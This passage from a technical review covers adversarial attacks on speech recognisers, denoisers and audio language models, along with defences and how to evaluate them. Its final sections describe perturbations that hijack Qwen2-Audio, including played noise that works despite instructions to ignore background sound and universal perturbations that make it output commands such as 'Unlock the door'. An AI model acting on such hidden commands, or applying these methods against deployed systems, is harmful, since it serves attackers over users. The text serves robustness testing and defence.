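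Near the limit of hearing, automatic scores can miss what a person notices. Schwarzer and colleagues made attacked inputs with the masking thresholds lowered by 8, 12 or 16 dB and compared them. They heard crackling in a sample made at 8 dB, the loosest setting, but it disappeared at 12 and 16 dB. Most of their automatic measures, including STOI and DNSMOS, showed no significant difference in quality between the three settings.

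A gradient search can also fool learned scores, as the attacks on denoisers showed. Attacks on DNSMOS and UTMOS produced low scores for speech that people found acceptable and high scores for speech full of noise. A fixed formula such as STOI is harder to fool but not immune, since attempts to produce intelligible speech by raising STOI failed.

### A minimum protocol

A tester with a modest budget can run an adequate check in a few days.

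1. Write down the claim and the standard it needs before anyone listens. For an inaudibility claim, also fix the highest ABX score that would still count as inaudible.
2. Draw at least 20 examples at random from the successful attacks. Use the saved files that made the model fail, not earlier versions, and don't pick them by ear.
3. Have people who did not work on the attack transcribe the altered clips, the originals, and the originals with random noise at the same SNR. Give each listener only one version of any sentence. If the attack was targeted, count how often anyone hears part of the target phrase. Replace transcription with the appropriate question if the model judges something other than words.
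4. For an inaudibility claim, add an ABX test with headphones and a stated playback level. Allow replays and hide any picture of the waveform. About 17 listeners on 20 clips give the 340 answers needed for a limit of 60%.
5. Include a few pairs with an obvious difference to catch people who aren't paying attention, and decide beforehand how many misses exclude a listener. In a same-or-different or single-clip test, include plenty of unaltered controls as well.
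6. Analyse the answers with a method that allows for shared clips and shared listeners. Report both ends of the interval and the score for each clip, since a good average can hide a few clips that everyone hears.
7. Correct the attack's success rate for invalid examples. If the model failed on 90% of recordings but listeners heard different words in a tenth of the sampled successes, the estimated rate of valid failures is 81%.

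## Telling a robust model from a failed search

A tester may call a model robust only because a poor search found nothing. A low attack success rate means either that few damaging perturbations exist within the limit or that the search missed them, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two. One working perturbation is enough to prove a weakness, but a failed search doesn't prove robustness, because that claim covers every perturbation within the limit, including those nobody has tried.

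### A denoiser with unusable gradients

In the attacks on speech denoisers, Full-SubNet+ lost about 0.34 points of STOI, the intelligibility score, while three other models lost more than 1. Schwarzer and colleagues could not explain the difference by the models' sizes or by whether they worked on waveforms or spectra. The difference came from the search for perturbations. The norm of Full-SubNet+'s gradient often grew to 10³⁰ or more, and the calculation became unstable even though the software clipped large gradients.

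A gradient of this size can't guide a search. STOI varies by at most 2, so a slope of 10³⁰ can hold over a distance of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁰. One step of a 16-bit file is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the gradient gives no information about any change the file can store. The calculation can also overflow. The largest standard 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so squaring an entry of 10³⁰ to compute the norm gives infinity. If the software then divides the gradient by that norm, every entry becomes zero and the perturbation stops changing.

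Schwarzer and colleagues call this pseudo-robustness and suggest that attacks without gradients might do better. A tester could also use 64-bit arithmetic, or replace the unstable part of the network with a smoother function on the backward pass. The model was only partly protected, since even this impaired search often turned its output into gibberish.

### Obfuscated gradients

The problem was well known from image models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading machine learning conference, all of which were presented as withstanding white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design made the gradients useless for a search. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, without exceeding the perturbation limits in the original papers.

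| Problem | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step without a useful derivative, or numerical errors | Keep the real step on the forward pass and use a smooth substitute on the backward pass |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A very long chain of computations | Express the input through other variables and search over those |

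The straight-through estimator is the simplest case of the first remedy, and it suits defences whose output stays close to their input. The substitute should replace the defence only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it on both passes made the attack far weaker or useless, presumably because the search then optimises against a model other than the one being tested.

The second remedy is called expectation over transformation. Suppose the true gradient for a sample is 1 and the defence's randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw has the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 25 draws reduces the standard deviation to 1 and the share of wrong signs to 16%.

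### Checks on the search

A tester who finds few failures should run at least these checks before reporting that a model is robust.

| Check | If the search works | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| More steps and restarts | The error rate levels off | It keeps rising |
| A larger limit | The attack eventually always succeeds | Success stays flat or stops short |
| Random noise at the same limit | The search does much more damage | Random draws find failures that the search missed |
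| Single-step and gradient-free attacks | The full search does at least as much damage | A weaker attack does more |
| Gradient norms | They are finite, and small nudges confirm the gradient | They are zero, infinite or enormous |
| An adaptive test | It does little more damage than the standard attack | It does much more |

The second, third and fourth checks come from five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The second check is easy to apply to speech. Once the peak limit equals the peak of the recording, the search can set δ = −x, which leaves digital silence. No recogniser can recover the words from silence, so an untargeted search that leaves the word error rate far below 100% at this limit has failed.

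*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes such a failure in image classifiers. Attacks that could change every pixel by its full range should have reduced accuracy to zero, but one iterative attack left it at 16%. On another version of the network, a single-step attack reduced accuracy to zero, but the iterative attacks did not. The paper attributes the problem to masked gradients under the cross-entropy loss.

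Some of this checking can be automated. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six indicators that software can compute from a search, with a fix for each kind of failure, and tests them on more than 15 models.

A defence can pass these checks without being robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that injects random noise into an image classifier's weights. Its developers had found none of the five warning signs. In one comparison, the classifier kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the defence had made the classifier slightly less robust.

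The most important test is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence being tested. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as freshly drawn noise. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their developers tuned them on other defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) demonstrates the procedure on thirteen published defences. For each defence, it examines the original paper and then the source code for reasons the defence might fail, and builds an attack around them.

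In a 2021 speech study, Żelasko and colleagues put a vocoder in front of DeepSpeech 2. It reduced each recording to a mel spectrogram and rebuilt the waveform, which removed much of the perturbation. With a recogniser also trained on noisy speech, the word error rate (WER) under PGD at a peak limit of 0.01 was 32.1%. It rose to 76.7% when they passed the gradients through the vocoder as well, even though the search took only seven steps. The vocoder resisted targeted attacks better. The adaptive attack raised the WER against the true words to 97.6%, but the WER against the attacker's phrase was still 93.0%.

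### Added noise and randomised smoothing

An adversarial perturbation depends on many small changes that align with the model's gradient, and much stronger random noise can mask its effect. Olivier and Raj tested this on Whisper base by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each recording before transcription.

| Noise | Clean WER | WER under PGD, 40 dB | WER under PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
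| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The noise removes more than half of the errors under attack but nearly triples them on clean speech. If the speech has an RMS level of 0.06, noise at σ = 0.02 is about 10 dB quieter than the speech and about 19 times as strong as a perturbation at 35 dB. Raising σ to 0.03 worsens the results in every column. The paper describes the attack as PGD and does not mention averaging gradients over noise draws, so an adaptive attack that does this might raise the error rate above 35.6%.

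Full randomised smoothing runs the model many times with fresh noise and takes a vote. This is easy when there are only a few possible answers, but sentences can vary in many ways. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically give 100 different transcripts. Averaging the recogniser's scores instead is possible for CTC models, but a few copies with very confident wrong scores could dominate the average. Olivier and Raj therefore used ROVER, a program that aligns several transcripts and keeps the most common word at each position.

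On DeepSpeech 2, noise at σ = 0.02 raised the clean WER from 9.7% to 63%. Voting over 16 transcripts reduced it to 50%, training on noisy speech reduced it to 16%, and the two together reduced it to 12%, so most of the recovery came from training. The attacks averaged gradients over 16 noisy passes and used the straight-through estimator for the noise filter that some versions of the defence included. Against the best model, a targeted attack needed perturbations ten times larger to produce even part of the attacker's sentence. This is better evidence than the Whisper figures because the attack took account of the defence.

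Noise can also block the attacker's chosen transcript without restoring the correct one. In the study by Żelasko and colleagues, noise at σ = 0.01 on DeepSpeech 2 raised the WER against the attacker's phrase from 5.1% to 80.1%, but the WER against the true words stayed near 99%.

### Removing what people can't hear

In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accept that adversarial examples will exist and try to make them audible. Their system filters the input of the Kaldi recogniser with the hearing model that attackers use to hide perturbations. It zeroes every time-frequency cell whose level is below the masking threshold plus a margin Φ, and discards frequencies below 200 or above 7,000 hertz. They then trained the recogniser on filtered speech.

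Ordinary recognisers seem to use inaudible detail. Filtering the input of the unmodified Kaldi raised its word error rate (WER) from 5.90% to 8.74%. The retrained recogniser had a WER of 6.10% on filtered speech at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14 dB.

The attacker knew about the filter and tried to make the model transcribe 50 recordings as the same sentence, with no limit on the perturbation. The team ran each attack at four learning rates and kept the quietest perturbation that succeeded. Segmental SNR is the average signal-to-noise ratio of 16-millisecond segments, and a negative value means the perturbation is stronger than the speech.

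| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, perturbation not masked | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, perturbation masked | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's headline result is that the defence forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise. This figure compares the masked attack on Kaldi with the attack at Φ = 12, where only two examples succeeded. At Φ = 0, where the filter removes only sound that the hearing model classes as inaudible, the difference is about 5 dB and every attack succeeded. Most of the protection therefore comes from also removing sound that the model classes as audible.

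The zero in the last row must come from a failed search. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the recording with someone clearly speaking the target sentence, as Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge. The search settings also affected the results. At Φ = 9, the smallest learning rate produced four successes, while the four rates together produced 27.

The gradient may also have limited the search. The attack sets the gradient to zero in every cell that the filter removes. If a cell lies 1 dB below the cut-off, raising it by 2 dB would bring it back and could change the transcript, but the search has no gradient to lead it there. Passing the gradient straight through the filter might reveal quieter examples than those in the table.

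A listening test with 355 people supports the claim that the examples found by the search sound bad. Listeners rated the quality of original recordings, attacks on Kaldi and attacks on Dompteur. For speech, the type of clip explained about 82% of the variation in ratings, and the listening device made almost no difference. The test can't show that every successful perturbation would be audible, because listeners heard only perturbations that this search produced.

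### Neural codecs

A neural audio codec can also serve as a defence, because a perturbation that does not change the codes disappears when the codec rebuilds the waveform. Prescott and colleagues placed three such codecs in front of Whisper base and wav2vec 2.0 and first attacked the recognisers without taking the codecs into account. At a peak limit of 0.001, the codecs reduced Whisper's WER from 38.5% to between 8.9% and 11.1%, while the conventional formats MP3 and Opus reduced it only to about 19%. An intermediate number of codebooks often worked best, because using few removed too much of the speech and using many preserved more of the perturbation.

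The next attack took the codec into account, using the straight-through estimator and averaging gradients over eight slightly noisy inputs.

| Defence for Whisper | WER, codec ignored, ε = 0.001 | WER, straight-through, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |

On the neural codecs, an attacker who knew about the defence and could make changes five times as large did less damage than one who didn't know about it. This is a clear warning sign that the search may have failed. The second column uses half of the recordings from the first, but that is unlikely to explain the pattern. The same method worked on MP3, so success against one defence does not show that an attack suits another.

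The plots of the loss confirmed the problem, since the straight-through search made little progress. The team then replaced the choice of the nearest codebook vector, during the search only, with a weighted average of all the vectors. The weight of vector j is

wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ² / τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ² / τ)

where dⱼ is its distance from the encoder's output and τ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest vector. In the earlier example of a codebook that contains only 0 and 1, the real quantiser turns 0.40 and 0.41 into the same code, but with τ = 0.1 the weighted averages are 0.119 and 0.142. The average therefore has a slope, and the slope depends on where the codebook vectors lie. The search lowers τ from about 1.0 to 0.1 as it runs, and the final score always uses the real codec.

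This attack caused much higher error rates with few or moderately many codebooks, and it largely removed the advantage of using an intermediate number. A developer who had chosen the codec setting from the earlier tests would have relied on a feature of the earlier attack rather than of the codec. The new attack is not a worst case either, because the team used one schedule for τ instead of tuning it for each codec.

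### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model itself. At each training step, the software searches for a damaging perturbation of the current recordings and then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered versions:

minimise over θ: average of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Adversarial training usually uses a PGD search for the inner maximum, which takes a lot of computation. It was one of the two defences in the 2018 review that did not depend on obfuscated gradients. An image classifier trained this way resisted the attacks better than most, but its accuracy was still only 47% at a limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues add that training against a peak limit gives only limited protection when perturbation size is measured in other ways.

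In speech, Liao and colleagues tested four versions of adversarial training on Whisper-small, along with AudioPure, which uses a generative model to clean the audio. Their own attack changes speech features and rebuilds the sound with a vocoder. The table cells are word error rates.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 8.4% |
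| PGD with momentum | 77.7% | 16.2–17.0% | 27.3% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 42.4% |
| Features and vocoder | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 70.9% |

The team computed all of these attacks on the undefended Whisper-small and then ran the same files through the defended versions. The low figures for PGD are therefore weak evidence of how adversarial training would fare against a search on the defended model itself. Even without such a search, the error rate rises from under 10% to as much as 39% as the waveform attack improves.

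The last row shows that defences tuned to waveform noise can miss other small changes to speech. Rebuilding the sound does not explain the errors, since recordings processed without the attack loss had a WER of only 6.6%. Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked speech at a WER of 5.5%, so people could still understand it. The attack does not keep its changes within a peak limit, so it does not disprove a claim of robustness within one, but it does show that such a claim covers only part of what an attacker could do.

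### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate guarantees that, for a particular input, no perturbation smaller than a stated radius can change the model's decision. The guarantee does not depend on how well anyone has searched for such a perturbation. Randomised smoothing can provide a certificate when the model chooses between a limited number of answers.

Suppose that the winning answer gets a share p of the votes under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Adding δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs, but if δ is small compared with σ, the shifted cloud largely overlaps the old one. The winner's share cannot fall below

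Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (not Dompteur's margin). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. The software has to estimate p from a limited number of draws, so it uses a cautious lower bound. If all 1,000 draws agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.9931 and the radius is 0.616. If all 100,000 draws agree, the radius is about 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation extends the radius by roughly half. More noise would also extend it, but only if the model still gave consistent answers.

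These radii are small for waveforms. With the σ of 0.02 from the Whisper test, 1,000 unanimous votes would certify an L2 radius of 0.049. For ten seconds of speech at an RMS level of 0.06, a perturbation of that size has an SNR of about 54 dB, which makes it much quieter than the attacks at 35 and 40 dB. Even this radius could rarely be certified for a recogniser, because its transcripts of noisy copies are seldom identical throughout.

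Shamsaie and Modarressi, of People Make Things, report a certificate for the Moshi-like dialogue model they attacked. During training, they add noise to the waveform in proportion to the masking threshold. They also add noise to the encoder's vectors just before the quantiser, with more noise in the directions where vectors with the same code naturally vary. They penalise differences between the model's responses with and without the noise. The deployed model runs without noise. The table gives their success rates for attacks at the masking threshold.

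| Defence | Attacker's response | Silenced | WER without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 7.4% |
| Gaussian noise in training | 41.5% | 39.8% | 8.3% |
| Smoothing of the waveform | 28.9% | 26.1% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 19.4% | 17.2% | 8.9% |
| Their method | 8.3% | 11.2% | 7.7% |

The certificate applies to a second version of the model, which makes each decision by a vote over 1,000 noise draws. It covers 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5 and can't extend beyond 0.616. These radii apply to the encoder's vectors, not to the sound. Shamsaie and Modarressi converted them to about −26 dB relative to the masking threshold by estimating, from sample recordings, how strongly the encoder amplifies small changes. Because the conversion relies on that estimate, the decibel figure is not itself a guarantee. The attacks ranged from −20 to 0 dB, so the certificate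 covers none of them. At 0 dB, a perturbation can have about 20 times the certified amplitude.

The fall from 91.7% to 8.3% is therefore evidence of robustness only if the search was good enough. The attacks took 1,000 steps with five restarts, which is thorough, but they used the straight-through estimator, which made little progress through the codecs in Prescott's study. The estimator clearly worked on the undefended model, but training with noise around the quantiser may have made it less effective on the defended one. The success rate also stayed below 9% at every limit from −20 to 0 dB, a tenfold range in amplitude, and the tests went no higher. Raising the limit until the attack succeeds, and repeating the search with weighted averages in place of the quantiser, would help show how much of the improvement is real.

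## What survives playback, compression and a change of model

Most of the attacks so far fed an altered file directly into the model used to find the perturbation. Their results apply to any attacker who can do the same, for example by uploading a recording to a transcription service that runs a public model and doesn't re-encode the sound. Developers can also use them to see how badly the model can fail on inputs close to a given recording. But they are weak evidence about a command played from a loudspeaker, or about a private model that the attacker has never seen. The perturbation was fitted only to the original waveform and model, while playback changes the waveform and a different model has different gradients.

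### Noise and compression

Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to change DeepSpeech's transcripts of ordinary speech still removed the target phrase from their 2018 examples. One reason is that their search keeps lowering the limit on the perturbation's size, so it ends with a perturbation that only just succeeds.

To make an example that survives a distortion, the tester applies the distortion during the search:

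minimise the average over t of ℓ(f(t(x + δ)), target) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here t is a distortion drawn at random, with a new draw for each gradient step. The same averaging works against randomised defences. To survive random noise at −30 dB, Carlini and Wagner's perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, or 3.2 times the amplitude. To survive MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder, or 5.6 times the amplitude. For MP3, t was always the same encoder, and they computed the gradient as if the encoder left its input unchanged.

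Adding these increases to the perturbations' average relative peak level of −31 dB would make them peak at about 9% and 16% of the speech's peak. The increases are only a rough guide, because the paper doesn't report how many recordings they come from.

### Simulated rooms

A microphone picks up the direct sound from a loudspeaker, followed by fainter copies that have bounced off the walls. The room impulse response r lists the strength of these arrivals sample by sample. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. A sound s then reaches the microphone as

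(r ∗ s)ₙ = r₀sₙ + r₁sₙ₋₁ + r₂sₙ₋₂ + …

This operation is called convolution. A real room has many echoes, but suppose r contains only the direct sound, with strength 1, and one echo with strength 0.5 that arrives 10 milliseconds later. At 200 hertz, 10 milliseconds is exactly two cycles, so the echo reinforces the direct sound and the amplitude rises to 1.5. At 250 hertz, it is two and a half cycles, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound and the amplitude falls to 0.5. The echo has shifted the balance between these two frequencies by 9.5 dB, and moving the microphone would shift it again.

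Qin and colleagues averaged the loss over simulated rooms. Their simulator computes r from the size of the room, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long echoes take to die away. They drew 1,000 random rooms for the search and another 100 from the same distribution for testing, so the attacker knew the kind of room but not the exact room. They first searched for a perturbation that worked in one random room, while lowering the peak limit. They then raised the limit by 300 or 400 steps on the 16-bit scale (about 1% of full scale) and required the perturbation to produce the target phrase in every room of a random set. Finally, they added the masking penalty.

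The table gives results for 100 recordings in the test rooms. For clean speech the reference is the true transcript, and for the attacks it is the target phrase.

| Recordings | Exact transcripts | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 31.4% | 15.4% |
| Attacks made without rooms, masked or not | 0% | – |
| Attacks made with rooms, limit raised by 300 | 63.0% | 14.5% |
| Attacks made with rooms, limit raised by 400 | 64.6% | 13.8% |
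| Attacks made with rooms, then masked | 49.7% | 23.0% |

In these rooms, the recogniser produced the attacker's phrase about twice as often as it transcribed clean speech without a mistake. The 49.7% success rate for masked examples seems to leave out the 19% that lost their robustness to rooms during the masking stage. If those count as failures, the rate is about 40%.

Perturbations that survived the rooms were also much easier to hear. Even with masking, listeners reported noise in 83% of clips. Playback in a room could make the noise still more noticeable, because the speech that masks a perturbation is often at a slightly different frequency, and a room can change the two by different amounts. If they were at 200 and 250 hertz in the example above, the room would make the perturbation 9.5 dB easier or harder to hear, depending on which of the two was at 200 hertz. Qin and colleagues'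 masking thresholds don't account for this. They computed the thresholds from the original recording, reasoning that a room changes speech and perturbation alike at each frequency.

Schwarzer and colleagues required their perturbation to stay below the masking thresholds after the room had changed it, but they gave the attacker exact knowledge of the room. This requirement makes clipping harder, because after clipping the perturbation as heard in the room, the software must find an original perturbation that the room would turn into the clipped one. Dividing by the room's response at each frequency does this only roughly, because a room can almost cancel some frequencies, which then cannot be restored. Further gradient steps can remove whatever still exceeds the thresholds, but the team still had to reduce its safety margin from 12 to 6 dB, which left a slight crackle. Three of the four denoisers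 still produced gibberish, including in tests with impulse responses recorded in real rooms. The exception was again Full-SubNet+, whose gradients are unstable.

### Real playback

A recorded impulse response captures the room along with the frequency responses of the loudspeaker and microphone. Schwarzer and colleagues note that it leaves out nonlinear distortion, automatic gain control and codec compression. A small loudspeaker playing loudly adds new frequencies, but convolving a sound with the impulse response can only change the strength and timing of frequencies already in it. Gain control changes the volume during the recording, and a codec discards detail that the perturbation may need.

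These omissions may matter a great deal. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples worked in simulated rooms but did not fully work when played aloud. They describe a 2018 study by Yakura and Sakuma whose examples survived real playback, but only with target phrases of two or three words. Those perturbations were often much larger, and one was stronger than the original recording.

In 2025, Sadasivan and colleagues tested real playback on Qwen2-Audio by playing four seconds of computed noise through the speaker of an HP Chromebook, recording it on an iPhone 15 and giving the recording to the model. During the search for this noise, they applied up to three simple distortions rather than simulating a room: moving a random part of the clip from the start to the end, adding uniform noise with a peak of 0.02, and deleting random frequency bands.

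| Distortions during the search | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and deleted bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Deleting bands probably helped by keeping the perturbation from depending on any one part of the spectrum, which a cheap loudspeaker might reproduce badly. The attack also worked when the model's instructions were to ignore background noise.

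This is good evidence that a perturbation can survive a real loudspeaker and microphone, but the test was easy. As in the team's tests on files, the noise played alone, with no speech to mask it. Its peak limit was 0.1 of full scale, and the study has no listening test. The ten trials behind each percentage differ only in the random seed for the model's answer, so they don't show whether the attack would work from another spot in the room or on another phone.

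The team also played noise alongside 25 clips of speech to disrupt the model's transcripts. They measured the perplexity of the model's answers, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words it produces. Average perplexity was 1.0 for clean speech, 3.0 with random noise and 14.1 with the computed noise. Perplexity is only an indirect sign of error, and the paper does not give a word error rate for these recordings.

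Playback also made the perturbation more fragile. Before playback, the noise that triggered "Hey Qwen" still worked every time after a 20% change in sample rate, and in 70% of trials after full-strength noise reduction. The version recorded on the phone failed every time under either treatment. The neural codec EnCodec stopped both versions at bitrates up to 12 kilobits per second, and at 24 only the original file ever worked. The search for the noise had not included any of these treatments. The team also tested time shifts, and the noise withstood them only when the search had included them. An attacker who expected a codec could include it too, though codecs make the search difficult.

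### Why perturbations transfer, or don't

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradients can compute a perturbation on another model and hope it transfers. In the linear approximation, the result depends on how often the two models' gradients have the same sign. Suppose they agree at 55% of samples, regardless of the size of the gradient entries. The perturbation then helps at 55% of samples and hurts at 45%, so it has 10% of the effect it would have with full agreement. For five seconds of speech, that is still about 23 times the typical effect of a perturbation with random signs. But to recover the full effect, the perturbation would have to be ten times as large, or 20 dB louder. A tight limit on size can therefore prevent transfer even between models whose gradients partly agree.

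Schwarzer and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations transferred almost not at all between denoisers. The table gives the average change in STOI, the intelligibility score, from a denoiser's input to its output.

| Perturbation made for | Demucs | Full-SubNet+ | FRCRN | MP-SENet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | −1.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Full-SubNet+ | 0.05 | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| FRCRN | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.99 | 0.08 |
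| MP-SENet | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −1.25 |

When perturbations computed on one denoiser were tested on another, the second denoiser improved the speech about as much as it normally does. Perturbations also did not transfer between three published versions of Demucs. To help the attacker, the team computed perturbations on two of these versions at once, raised the masking thresholds by 12 dB and tested the third version. Its output was slightly worse, particularly with loud background noise, but the speech was still intelligible.

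*TransferBreaker*, from October 2026, reports the opposite for speech recognisers. Companies often take a public model, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the result private. To test this case, the study fine-tuned four public models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of speech per language. It then computed a separate perturbation for each test recording on the public model, at an SNR of 27 dB, and gave the altered files to the fine-tuned model. The average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

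In a test on Polish parliamentary speech, increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the word error rate (WER) under attack by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%. Putting a denoiser in front of the model helped more, reducing the WER of fine-tuned Whisper-medium on Polish from 86.7% to 64.2%.

The two studies differ in at least three ways:

| | Denoisers | Fine-tuned recognisers |
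|---|---|---|
| Relation between the models | Different designs, or versions of one design | The target starts from the public model's parameters |
| Limit | 12 dB below the masking threshold in the main test | SNR of 27 dB, with noise that may be audible in pauses |
| Failure | Unintelligible sound | Wrong words in the transcript |

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so they can't show which matters most. The masking limit clearly has some effect, since Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which audible perturbations transferred between denoisers. But raising the thresholds by 12 dB made little difference in their own test. The recognisers, meanwhile, kept most of their inherited weakness after 1,000 hours of fine-tuning. I think shared parameters are the main reason for the difference. Fine-tuning one of the denoisers and attacking the result under the same masking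 limit would test this directly.

### Fine-tuning against transfer

*TransferBreaker* also proposes a defence, a form of adversarial training aimed at this attack. Standard adversarial training computes perturbations on the model as it changes. This method computes half of them on the fixed public model, because that is the model an attacker would use. For the other half, each step of the search follows a mixture of two gradients:

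(1 − s/2) · g_public / ‖g_public‖₁ + (s/2) · g_private / ‖g_private‖₁

Here s rises to 1 during the search, so the mixture starts close to the public model's gradient and ends with equal weights. This favours perturbations that work on both models. The training loss is

L(x) + 4 · L(x + δ) + 2.5 · ‖h(x + δ) − h_public(x)‖² / d

The first two terms are the usual losses on the clean and altered recordings. The third compares the private encoder's output for the altered recording, h(x + δ), with the public encoder's output for the clean one, and d is the number of values compared. This term penalises the model if the perturbation changes its internal representation of the speech.

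With this defence, the average WER under attack was 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial training. The WER on clean speech was 18.9%, 2.5 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. For Whisper-medium, each pass through the training data took 5.2 hours instead of 0.42.

The 27.8% applies to an attacker who uses only the public model and doesn't adapt to the defence. Other attacks, designed to transfer better or run for 1,000 steps, raised the WER by up to 3.6 points in individual tests. Knowing the defence helped attackers far more. An attacker can apply the published defence to the same public model, using other recordings, and compute perturbations on the resulting copy. The next table gives the WER of two defended models as the attacker's knowledge increases.

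| What the attacker has | Whisper-medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 23.9% |
| The public model | 24.2% | 32.7% |
| A copy trained with the defence on other speech | 44.1% | 48.9% |
| A copy trained with the defence on the same speech | 48.6% | 53.4% |
| The private model itself | 57.5% | 61.0% |

Across the six combinations of model and language in that test, an attacker with a copy trained on other speech reached an average WER of 43.1%. Since the method is public, this is a better estimate of the remaining risk than 27.8%. An attacker with gradients from the private model reached a WER between 54.5% and 61.0%, about the same as for standard adversarial training. The study tested only untargeted attacks on files, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could make a private model output a chosen sentence, or whether the perturbations would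 survive playback.

### One perturbation for many recordings

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech has no time to compute a perturbation for each sentence, but can compute a universal perturbation in advance and add it to whatever the person says. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) describes one built for DeepSpeech from 5,000 recordings.

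1. Start with a perturbation v of zero, about nine seconds long.
2. Take the next recording, add v and compare the transcript with the one for the clean recording.
3. If fewer than half of the characters have changed, search for a small extra perturbation that changes enough of them. Add it to v and clip v to the peak limit.
4. Go through all the recordings in this way, and repeat until v works on a chosen share of a separate set.

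Each added perturbation is fitted to one recording, and clipping can undo part of an earlier one, so the method works only if the same changes to the sound damage many transcripts. The team tested the resulting perturbation, v, on recordings it had not used in the search and on a WaveNet-based recogniser with a different design. It counted an attack as successful if more than half of the characters in the transcript changed.

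| Peak limit, 16-bit scale | Relative peak level | Success, DeepSpeech | Success, WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% |

When the limit on its size was highest, the perturbation transferred to an unrelated recogniser in most cases, so transfer does not always require shared parameters. Transfer weakened quickly as the limit fell, as expected from the linear argument.

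The 2019 perturbation could only ruin transcripts. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, made universal perturbations that produce a chosen command. Qwen2-Audio passes sound through a Whisper encoder and gives the resulting vectors to a language model. The team synthesised a voice speaking the command, recorded the encoder's vectors for it, and searched for one δ that moves the vectors for any recording towards them:

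loss = average over frames of [1 − cos(h(x + δ), h(command))]

The search needs gradients only for the encoder, which many products take from a public model even when their language model is private. Ziv and colleagues trained a separate perturbation for each of three commands, including "Unlock the door", with a peak limit of 0.02, about 7 dB higher than 300 on the 16-bit scale. They tested each perturbation on 1,000 recordings from each of three other speech datasets. The model's output matched the command in 72.8% to 92.6% of cases on average. All the tests used Qwen2-Audio, so they don't establish that the same perturbation would control another product with the same encoder.

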